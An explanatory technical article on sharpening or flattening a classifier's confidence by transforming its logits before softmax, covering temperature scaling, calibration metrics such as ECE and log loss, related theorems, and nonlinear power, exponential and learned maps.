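# Transforming a classifier's logits before softmax to sharpen its confidence without retraining

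## Logits, softmax and what it means to sharpen a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. For each input, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Logits can take any positive or negative value, and their sum isn't fixed. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities.

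Users can alter a trained classifier's logits before softmax. For example, dividing them all by the same positive number makes the probabilities more lopsided or more even without changing the predicted label. This takes little compute because it requires no retraining. Sharpening moves probability towards the predicted label. This makes the classifier appear more confident, which matters when a person or another program acts on that confidence, but it can't make a single classifier right more often.

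### From logits to probabilities

Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the logits of $K$ classes. Softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every score positive, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. Larger logits get larger probabilities, so the classes keep their ranking. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the predicted label, and the confidence margin is the difference between that probability and the second-highest one. For example, three classes with logits (2, 1, 0) have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to about 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

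Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit does not change the probabilities. It multiplies each exponential and the sum in the denominator by $e^c$, so the factor cancels. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) therefore give identical probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, because the ratio of class $i$'s probability to class $j$'s is $e^{z_i - z_j}$. A top logit of 100 does not indicate high confidence if the runner-up is 99.9.

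The simplest way to change confidence is to stretch or shrink those differences. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T > 0$ gives

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. A temperature below 1 sharpens, and one above 1 flattens. For the logits (2, 1, 0), with margins computed before rounding:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Confidence margin | Leader's odds over runner-up |
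|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.75 | 7.4 to 1 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42 | 2.7 to 1 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.6 to 1 |

Halving the temperature $T$ doubles every difference between logits and so squares every ratio between probabilities. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, provided no other class ties with it.

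Someone who receives only probabilities from a classifier, without the logits, can still change its temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has exactly the same effect as dividing the logits by $T$. This works because the logarithm of $p_k$ differs from $z_k$ by a constant that is the same for every class, so it cancels as shown above. For example, squaring 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and rescaling gives the $T = 0.5$ row of the table, up to rounding.

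### When confidence is true

A confidence of 0.8 is useful if it means something, and the natural meaning is that predictions made with confidence 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time. A classifier with this property at every level of confidence is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p,$$

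where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence implies. An underconfident one is right more often. Sharpening raises confidence and leaves accuracy alone, so it can only repair underconfidence. Overconfidence calls for a temperature above 1.

With finite data nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each one. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

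$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Here is a made-up classifier with 200 predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The ECE is (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.06) / 200 = 0.07. This value doesn't show that the classifier is underconfident in every bin. If the accuracies had been 0.45, 0.60 and 0.84, the classifier would have been overconfident in every bin and its ECE would still have been 0.07. To distinguish the two cases, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a signed number, mean confidence minus accuracy over a whole set of questions. For the table above it is 0.76 − 0.83 = −0.07, and the minus sign indicates underconfidence.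 However, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when the signed number is calculated.

More seriously, ECE can be better for a model that ignores its input than for one that never errs. Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, considers 30 examples, 20 from one class and 10 from the other. A model that always gives these classes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 has a perfect ECE of 0. A second model always gives the true class a probability of 0.9. It is right 100% of the time at 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0.1. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so two studies that bin differently may report different values for the same classifier.

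ECE as defined here measures calibration only for the predicted label. Flach distinguishes stricter conditions, which require the probability of every class, or the whole list of probabilities taken together, to match observed frequencies. Calibration for the predicted label is enough for deciding whether to trust that label, but not for decisions where some mistakes are worse than others, because those also depend on the probabilities of the other classes.

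### Log loss and the calibration set

The usual way to choose a temperature is to minimise log loss, which is the average, over labelled examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. An example's loss is 0.11 if the true class gets a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gets 0.5, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01, so log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

Log loss is useful because truthful probabilities minimise it, which makes it a proper scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected log loss of about 0.61. Hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.69, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.76. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Flach's input-blind model shows. That model's log loss is 0.64, compared with 0.11 for the model that never errs. Log loss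 also varies smoothly with the temperature, whereas ECE can jump when a prediction crosses the edge of a bin.

A low log loss reflects both truthful probabilities and good separation of the classes, so comparing the log loss of two networks does not settle which is better calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative to minimizing log loss from Clarté and colleagues (2023), who choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy.

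This procedure minimises log loss again, even though most networks already minimise it during training. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for why this helps. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident about them. It then becomes more confident on new inputs too, although it makes more mistakes on them.

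The temperature must be chosen using data the network was not trained on. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly. Sharpening then raises the probability of the true class on every example, so minimizing the training loss would push $T$ toward zero and the predictions toward total certainty. Practitioners therefore keep back a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. The network misclassifies some of these at its usual rate for new data, and the loss on each error grows without bound as $T$ approaches zero, which penalizes excessive confidence. A modest calibration set is often enough because a single temperature is hard to overfit. Measuring the result requires a third set, used neither for training nor for choosing the temperature.

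A calibration set can still be so small that it contains no errors, in which case the best temperature on it is again zero. Mattei and Loureiro mention a simple safeguard of forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the adjusted model is never more confident than the original, but this rules out sharpening. Their other suggestion, a mild penalty that keeps the fitted temperature away from extremes, still allows it.

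### Where the idea came from

Using temperature to correct probabilities predates modern neural networks. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace one to the statistician David Cox in 1958. Cox wanted to test probability forecasts of events with two outcomes. His test in effect estimates the factor $1/T$ by which the forecasts' log-odds should be multiplied, and checks whether it differs from 1. A factor above 1 meant that the forecasts needed sharpening because, in Cox's words, the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". Medical statisticians still use tests of this type. *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*, a 2026 study of patients who had had a kidney removed, reports a "calibration slope", for which the ideal value is 1.

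Support vector machines are classifiers that output a score that can't be read directly as a probability. Platt (1999) first trained the machine and then fitted an S-shaped curve from the score $z$ to a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-(az+b)})$, with two adjustable numbers $a$ and $b$. Setting $b$ to zero and writing $a$ as $1/T$ gives temperature scaling for two classes. Unlike temperature, $b$ shifts the balance between the classes and can change predicted labels.

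*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) made temperature familiar to people who work on neural networks, but it used temperature to flatten predictions for distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Much of what the large network has learned is in the tiny probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image of a handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, which shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. At $T = 1$ both probabilities are too small to influence training. At $T = 20$ the 3 gets half the probability of the 2 and the 7 gets about a third, so the small network can learn from the difference. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when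 it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at $T = 20$. After training, its temperature was set back to 1.

Guo and colleagues then used temperature to calibrate neural networks, most of which they found to be overconfident. So for some years, correcting a network's confidence usually meant lowering it.

### Two reasons to sharpen

One reason to sharpen a classifier's predictions is to make its confidence match its accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on the kind of photographs they trained on. For one of them, ConvNeXt, a fitted temperature cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that the confidence language models report in their own answers was too low on question sets they answered well and too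 high on harder tasks. So whether a given classifier needs sharpening has to be tested, and the result can change with the inputs.

The other reason to sharpen a model is to give it more weight in a combination. Averaging the probabilities of several models is a common way to gain accuracy, and a confident model affects the average more than a less confident one. Suppose one model gives the probabilities (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) from the worked example and another gives (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). Their average favours the second class, by about 0.52 to 0.38. Sharpening only the first model, with $T = 0.5$, makes the average favour the first class, by about 0.48 to 0.46, although each model still predicts the same class as before. The temperature that works best for the combination may differ from the one that best calibrates the sharpened model on its own.

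Such combinations can help defend classifiers against attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, often an image whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice. A robust classifier is trained to keep its label under such alterations, which typically makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *MixedNUTS* (2024), which combines a robust classifier with a more accurate one, describes an attack in terms of the confidence margin. The attacker searches the permitted alterations for the one that most reduces the original label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, and succeeds if that lead becomes negative. Sharpening a classifier on its own offers no protection, because a label-preserving map never turns a negative lead into a positive one. Sharpening the robust classifier before averaging it with the other model can protect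 the combination, if the robust classifier still has the right label and sharpening gives it enough weight to determine the result.

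## What can be proved about a single temperature

A temperature is a single number, so its effects are simple enough to work out exactly. Mattei and Loureiro collected the main theorems for classifiers and added one of their own. These theorems establish how changing the temperature affects one prediction and which temperature minimises log loss. They guarantee much less about how predictions for different inputs compare.

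### The power form

Write $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$ at $T = 1$. Dividing the logits by $T$ gives the same result as raising the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{p_1^{1/T} + \dots + p_K^{1/T}}.$$

Successive temperatures therefore multiply. Applying $T = 2$ and then $T = 0.5$ restores the original probabilities, so a change of temperature destroys no information, but rounding can. A probability rounded to zero has no logarithm, so the Python library scikit-learn adds a tiny positive constant before taking logarithms, as its guide *Probability calibration* explains. Classes whose probabilities have all rounded to zero then get the same logit, even if their original probabilities differed.

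### Lower temperatures are sharper by every common measure

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy of the softmax output is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes have equal shares. With three classes, the maximum is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the entropy is 1.02 at $T = 2$, 0.83 at $T = 1$ and 0.44 at $T = 0.5$.

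Entropy always falls as the temperature falls, unless all the logits are equal. The proof starts from the softmax denominator, $Z(T) = \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to $1/T$ gives the mean logit, $E_T[z] = \sum_k p_k(T)\,z_k$. Differentiating again gives the variance of the logits under the same probabilities, $\text{Var}_T(z)$. Since $\log p_k(T) = z_k/T - \log Z(T)$, the entropy equals $\log Z(T) - E_T[z]/T$, and therefore

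$$\frac{dH}{d(1/T)} = E_T[z] - E_T[z] - \frac{1}{T}\text{Var}_T(z) = -\frac{1}{T}\text{Var}_T(z).$$

When a classifier is nearly certain, one class has almost all the probability, so the variance is close to zero and further sharpening barely changes the entropy.

The derivative of $\log p_k(T)$ with respect to $1/T$ is $z_k - E_T[z]$, so sharpening raises the probability of every class whose logit is above the mean. The top class always gains, but the runner-up can also gain at first. For the logits (2, 1.9, 0), the runner-up's probability rises from 0.41 at $T = 2$ to 0.44 at $T = 1$, then falls to 0.40 at $T = 0.25$. The margin between the two highest probabilities still widens throughout, because it equals the top probability times $1 - e^{-g/T}$, where $g$ is the gap between the two highest logits, and both factors grow as $T$ falls.

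Measures of sharpness can disagree about which of two unrelated distributions is sharper. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a lower entropy than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) but also a lower top probability. Majorisation is a stricter comparison that avoids this ambiguity. One distribution majorises another if, for every k, its k largest probabilities sum to at least as much as the other's k largest. Neither distribution in the example majorises the other.

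For any given logits, the distribution at a lower temperature majorises the one at a higher temperature. Mattei and Loureiro trace this result to Marshall and Olkin (1965). Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, give an elementary proof. Because temperatures multiply, it's enough to compare $T = 1$ with some $T > 1$. Let $A(T)$ be the sum of $e^{z/T}$ over the $L$ highest logits and $B(T)$ the sum over the rest. If $z_i$ is in the first group and $z_j$ in the second, then

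$$e^{z_i}\,e^{z_j/T} \ge e^{z_i/T}\,e^{z_j},$$

because this only requires $(z_i - z_j)(1 - 1/T)$ not to be negative. Adding up the inequality over all such pairs gives $A(1)B(T) \ge A(T)B(1)$, or

$$\frac{A(1)}{B(1)} \ge \frac{A(T)}{B(T)}.$$

For every $L$, the odds of the top $L$ classes against the rest are therefore at least as high at $T = 1$. So entropy, the top probability, the sum of squared probabilities and many other measures all rank any two temperatures in the same order of sharpness.

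### The closest prediction with a given entropy

Temperature also changes a prediction as little as possible, in one particular sense. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution $q$ to a distribution $p$ is

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $p$ has a single top class and gives no class a probability of zero, then the distribution with a chosen entropy $h$ that has the smallest divergence to $p$ is $p$ itself at a different temperature. Mattei and Loureiro trace a version of this theorem to Sgarro (1978).

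A short proof uses the power form. Entropy rises steadily from 0 to $\log K$ as the temperature rises, so for any $h$ between them exactly one temperature $T$ gives $p(T)$ that entropy. Let $q$ be any distribution with the same entropy. Substituting the power form into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}(p(T)\,\|\,p) + T\cdot\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p(T)).$$

The last term is positive unless $q$ is $p(T)$, so every other candidate is further from $p$.

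Mattei and Loureiro illustrate this with a target entropy of 0.9. The prediction (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) is too spread out and needs $T \approx 0.25$, while (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) is too sharp and needs $T \approx 2.7$. Other measures of distance would generally give other distributions. The theorem also concerns distance from the original prediction, which may be far from the truth.

### The only linear map that keeps every label

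Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same number. Guo and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $K$ numbers. It can correct a classifier that confuses two particular classes, or one that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. But it can also change the predicted label. If $W$ multiplies the second logit by 1.1 and leaves the first unchanged, (2, 1.9) becomes (2, 2.09), and the prediction switches from the first class to the second.

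Mattei and Loureiro prove that this risk is unavoidable. If $Wz + b$ has the same top class as $z$ for every possible $z$, and the same tied classes where there are ties, then it gives exactly the same probabilities as some temperature. The proof tests the map on a few simple inputs:

1. If all the logits are zero, every class ties. The output is $b$, so all the entries of $b$ must be equal.
2. Set the logits of classes $i$ and $k$ to 1 and the rest to 0. These two classes tie, so rows $i$ and $k$ of the output must be equal. Now set the logit of a third class $j$ to 1 as well. Rows $i$ and $k$ must still be equal, so column $j$ of $W$ must add the same amount to both. All the entries of a column are therefore equal, except perhaps the one on the diagonal.
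3. If all the logits are 1, every class ties again. This forces the diagonal entry to exceed the rest of its column by the same amount in every column. Call this amount $1/T$.
4. If only the first logit is 1, the first class must win, so $1/T$ is positive.

The output for class $k$ is therefore $z_k/T$ plus a term that is the same for all classes, which cancels in the softmax. (With two classes, step 3 alone determines the form of $W$.) The same result holds for Dirichlet calibration, which applies a matrix to the log probabilities instead of the logits.

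Any label-preserving map more flexible than temperature must therefore be nonlinear, for example by letting the temperature depend on the input. But the theorem requires labels to stay the same for every possible list of logits. A real classifier produces only some of these, so a matrix close to $1/T$ times the identity might change few or no labels on actual data, and some of those changes might correct errors. A more practical objection to matrix scaling is that it has $K(K+1)$ parameters to fit, or 10,100 for 100 classes, so it can easily overfit a small calibration set.

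### Finding the best temperature

For one labelled example with true class $y$, the log loss at temperature $T$ is

$$-\frac{z_y}{T} + \log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

The first term is linear in $1/T$. The second is $\log Z(T)$, whose second derivative with respect to $1/T$ is the variance of the logits and so is never negative. Log loss is therefore convex in $1/T$, and so is its average over many examples. *VOLTA* (2026) contains the same argument. Log loss is not convex in $T$ itself, because it levels off at $\log K$ as $T$ grows. But each $T$ corresponds to one $1/T$, so a search over $T$ still can't get stuck in a false minimum.

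This makes fitting easy. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use bisection in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They check whether the loss is rising or falling at the midpoint of a range, discard the half that can't contain the minimum, and repeat this 30 times. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of calibration methods, describes the same procedure.

At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. For each example the slope is $E_T[z] - z_y$, so the logits of the true classes must on average equal the expected logits under the classifier's own probabilities. Equivalently, the observed log loss must equal the classifier's average entropy, which is the loss it would have on average if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident classifier's loss is higher than its average entropy, and raising $T$ closes the gap. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) derives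 temperature scaling from a similar condition. Among all ways to assign probabilities to the calibration examples so that the expected logits are on average at least as high as those of the true classes, temperature scaling has the most total entropy. Because this is one condition on the whole set, it produces one temperature for the whole set.

If the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss has no minimum at any positive temperature. The true class always has the highest logit, so $E_T[z] - z_y$ is negative for every example, and the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. A single error prevents this, but small calibration sets often contain none. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples.

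If the classifier really never errs, a temperature of zero is correct. Otherwise it needs a safeguard, ideally one that still allows sharpening. Berta and colleagues mix the fitted probabilities with a small uniform share:

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,p_k(T) + \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K},$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration examples. With 100 examples and 10 classes, confidence can't exceed 0.991, so a later mistake can't cause an infinite loss. But if $T$ has already fallen almost to zero, practically every input gets that same confidence of 0.991, and confidence no longer helps to tell safe predictions from doubtful ones.

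### What a lower log loss means

Expected log loss consists of calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. Refinement error reflects how well the classifier separates the classes. Berta and colleagues prove that a reversible map leaves refinement error unchanged, since any further adjustment could start by undoing the map. Changing the temperature is reversible, so any resulting reduction in expected log loss comes entirely from calibration error. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes this point for two classes.

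This calibration error covers the probabilities of all classes, whereas ECE covers only that of the predicted label. Changing the temperature can therefore lower one and raise the other. Suppose a classifier gives every input the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But its probability for the third class is too low, which increases the log loss. The temperature that minimises log loss is about 1.45, which lowers it from 1.01 to 0.99. This temperature also lowers confidence to 0.52, which raises the ECE to 0.08.

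*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) also argues that minimising log loss need not reduce calibration error, and proposes minimising a smoothed version of that error. The choice may matter little for a single temperature. Dabah and Tirer fitted temperatures for six image classifiers, once by minimising log loss and once by minimising ECE, and the two temperatures differed by less than 0.1 for each classifier. For one network they were 1.44 and 1.52, respectively.

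### What a change of temperature can reorder

Temperature keeps the ranking of the classes for each input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −9) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (1.6, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The reason is clear from writing confidence in terms of the gaps between the top logit and the others:

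$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the other classes. The first input has one serious rival, at a gap of 1. The second has two, each at a gap of 1.6. At high temperatures the number of rivals matters most, and at low temperatures the distance to the closest one does. These two inputs change places at $T \approx 0.87$. With only two classes there is one gap, so the order of the inputs never changes.

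How often temperature changes the confidence ranking matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to accept. Two inputs change places if their confidences cross anywhere between $T = 1$ and the fitted temperature, and how many pairs do so depends on the data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example but uses too narrow a condition, suggesting that temperature can help only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, those whose confidences are equal at the fitted temperature. Some evidence suggests that reordering has visible effects. In experiments for *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), calibrating first allowed shorter lists of candidate labels.

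Sharpening makes each prediction more lopsided, but it can make the average over many inputs more even. Suppose a two-class classifier gives class A a probability of 0.6 on six inputs out of ten and 0.05 on the other four, for an average of 0.38. At $T = 0.25$ the two probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.00, and the average rises to 0.50, an even split between the classes. As $T$ approaches zero, the average rises to 0.60. Someone who averages probabilities to estimate how common a class is would therefore get a different answer at each temperature. Mattei and Loureiro explain that majorisation holds for each input separately but can fail for averages. They also construct a toy language model whose overall entropy sometimes falls as the temperature rises.

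### When one temperature is enough

None of these theorems guarantees that the best temperature will make the classifier well calibrated. Fitting $T$ ensures only that no other temperature would give a lower loss on the calibration set. For two classes, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) shows that a classifier is close to calibrated if no adjustment in a broad family of gentle adjustments could reduce its expected loss by much, and far from calibrated if one could. Temperature changes are only a small part of that family.

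In some idealised cases, one temperature is enough to calibrate a classifier perfectly. Suppose two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear classifier computes the log-odds of the first class as a weighted sum of the input's features. Berta and colleagues prove that a single temperature then removes all of its calibration error, even if the weights are wrong, as long as inputs from the first class get higher log-odds on average than inputs from the second.

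The result fails if the two classes have different spreads. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) that the correct adjustment then includes the square of the log-odds. Suppose the classifier's log-odds have mean 1 and standard deviation 2 for the first class, and mean −1 and standard deviation 1 for the second. The classifier gives an input with log-odds of −5 a 0.007 probability of belonging to the first class. The true probability is 0.94, because a value so far from both means is much more likely to come from the wider distribution. No temperature or other order-preserving map of the log-odds can fix this, although such extreme inputs are rare.

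Overlapping classes cause a different problem. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) considers networks that fit every training label with high confidence and whose logits change little near each training example. Where two classes overlap, the true probabilities might be 50% each, but the network assigns nearly all the probability to the label of the nearest training example. Raising $T$ spreads probability over all $K$ classes, when it should go only to the two plausible ones. The paper proves that for such networks, with many classes and substantial overlap, even a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities does essentially no better than a uniform guess.

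The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. On artificial data with two heavily overlapping classes, the reported log loss after temperature scaling is 4.30. A very high temperature would have brought any two-class model to about 0.69, the loss of a uniform guess. The fitted temperatures were therefore far from the best temperatures, and the experiment does not show how well they would have done.

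Real networks and data seldom match the assumptions of any of these theorems. Mattei and Loureiro leave open why a single temperature works as well as it does, given that the ideal adjustment is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases.

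## Power, exponential and learned maps of the logits

A single temperature scales every gap between logits by the same factor, so it can't raise confidence on some inputs and lower it on others. A more flexible map that keeps every predicted label has to be nonlinear. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, distinguish maps that apply the same nonlinear function to each logit from maps that let the temperature depend on the input.

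### One function for every logit

An elementwise map replaces each logit $z_k$ with $f(z_k)$. If $f$ is strictly increasing, the map keeps the ranking of the classes, including ties. It widens the gap between two logits if $f$ rises by more than the distance between them, and narrows it if $f$ rises by less. A curved $f$ can therefore sharpen some predictions and flatten others.

Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, prove that a continuous elementwise map keeps all orderings and ties only if every class shares one increasing function. The function must be shared because any two classes might have the same logit $x$. They must still tie after the map, so their functions must agree at $x$. Since $x$ can be any number, the functions must be identical.

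A signed power raises the size of a logit to a power $a > 0$ and keeps its sign:

$$f(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^a.$$

Raising logits to a power has to preserve their signs, because plain squaring would put −3 above −2. It also differs from raising probabilities to a power, which only changes the temperature. With two classes, cubing logits of 3 and 2 widens their gap from 1 to 19 and raises confidence from 0.73 to almost 1, but cubing logits of 0.5 and 0 narrows their gap from 0.5 to 0.125 and lowers confidence from 0.62 to 0.53.

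The exponential map $f(z) = e^{az}$, with $a > 0$, is steep for high logits and almost flat for low ones. At $a = 1$, the gap between logits of 10 and 9 grows to about 13,900, while the gap between −9 and −10 shrinks to less than 0.0001. The map therefore separates the leading classes sharply and gives the weakest ones almost equal probabilities.

A clamp raises logits below a lower limit $l$ to $l$ and reduces those above an upper limit $u$ to $u$. It never reverses the order of two classes, but it can make them tie. An upper limit of 5 turns (9, 6, 0) into (5, 5, 0), so the predicted label depends on how the software breaks ties. A lower limit is safer because it keeps the label as long as the top logit is above the limit, although it erases the ranking among classes whose logits fall below it.

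A soft cap, $f(z) = s\tanh(z/s)$, approaches the limits $-s$ and $s$ smoothly instead of cutting off. Its slope never exceeds 1, so it shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the softmax output. It is strictly increasing in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make different logits equal. With $s = 30$ and 32-bit floating-point numbers, logits of 310 and 300 both become exactly 30.

### Temperatures that vary and mix

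Mattei and Loureiro list two nonlinear extensions of temperature scaling. One uses a neural network to choose the temperature for each input. In parameterized temperature scaling, a 2022 method, the network takes the logits $z$ and outputs a positive number $T(z)$, and each logit $z_k$ becomes $z_k/T(z)$. Dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number preserves their ranking.

As $T$ rises from zero, the confidence in an untied prediction falls from 1 toward $1/K$, so a large enough network could give the predicted label any confidence in between by setting $T$. But that value of $T$ also determines how the other classes share the remaining probability.

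The other extension averages several temperatures of the same model:

$$p_k = \sum_m w_m\,p_k(T_m),$$

where the weights $w_m$ are not negative and sum to 1. Ensemble temperature scaling, a 2020 method that Zhao and colleagues use as a baseline, mixes a fitted temperature, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution. Every part of the mixture ranks the classes in the same way, apart from the uniform part, which ranks none of them. The average therefore has that ranking too, unless the uniform part gets all the weight. Averages of different classifiers lack this protection because their rankings can disagree.

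For the logits (2, 1, 0), an equal-weight average of the softmax probabilities at $T = 0.5$ and $T = 2$ gives 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, compared with the original 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first and last classes both gain probability while the middle one loses it, which no single temperature can achieve for these logits.

| Map | Formula | Label | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed power, $a > 0$ | $\operatorname{sign}(z_k)\,\lvert z_k\rvert^a$ | Kept | Kept |
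| Exponential, $a > 0$ | $e^{a z_k}$ | Kept | Kept |
| Clamp | $\min(\max(z_k, l), u)$ | Top classes can tie | Classes can tie |
| Soft cap | $s\tanh(z_k/s)$ | Kept, except for ties from rounding | Kept, except for ties from rounding |
| Learned function, increasing by construction | $F(z_k)$ with $F' > 0$ | Kept | Kept |
| Learned function, increasing through a penalty | $f(z_k)$ | Usually kept | Usually kept |
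| Input-dependent temperature | $z_k/T(z)$ | Kept | Kept |
| Mixture of temperatures | $\sum_m w_m\,p_k(T_m)$ | Kept | Kept |

### The shift problem

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it can change them if a nonlinear map is applied to the logits before softmax. The logits (3, 2, 0) and (1, 0, −2) differ by a shift of 2, and both give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Cubing turns them into (27, 8, 0) and (1, 0, −8). The first list then gives the top class a probability of nearly 1, and the second gives it 0.73.

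Log loss depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't directly favor one shift of the logits over another. The shift can also vary between inputs, so a nonlinear map may give very different confidences to two photographs that originally had identical probabilities. A fitted map can make use of this if the network is right more often on inputs with a high average logit, but the map then relies on a property of the network that the original probabilities don't show.

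Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, give the exact condition for a shift to be harmless. Let $g$ stand for everything that happens to the logits before softmax, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a list of ones. The condition is

$$\text{softmax}(g(z + c\mathbf{1})) = \text{softmax}(g(z)) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } c.$$

Adding a constant to every logit must change every output of $g$ by the same amount. Temperature scaling and adding a fixed bias to each class both meet this condition, but a soft cap does not. With $s = 2$, a soft cap gives a confidence of 0.52 for the logits (3, 2, 0) and 0.67 for (1, 0, −2), which are the same logits with 2 subtracted from each.

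Every curved elementwise map fails the condition, which requires $f(x + c) - f(x)$ to be the same at every $x$. The only continuous functions with that property are straight lines, and an increasing straight line is equivalent to temperature scaling because its constant term cancels in the softmax.

Kadav and colleagues needed the condition because they shift logits on purpose. They compress the last layer of language models by storing its weights as 4-bit numbers. Before rounding, they subtract a multiple of the average row of weights from every row. This shifts all the logits of an input equally, so the probabilities computed from the unrounded weights stay the same, but the rounding errors change. For Phi-4-mini, with the simplest rounding method, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and compressed predictions fell from 1.23 to 0.35.

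One of their models, Gemma 4, applies a soft cap to its logits, so the shift would have changed its predictions. They therefore add the removed amount back just before the cap, which takes little computation. A model with a fitted power or exponential map would need the same correction. Without it, the shift alone could change the compressed model's confidence.

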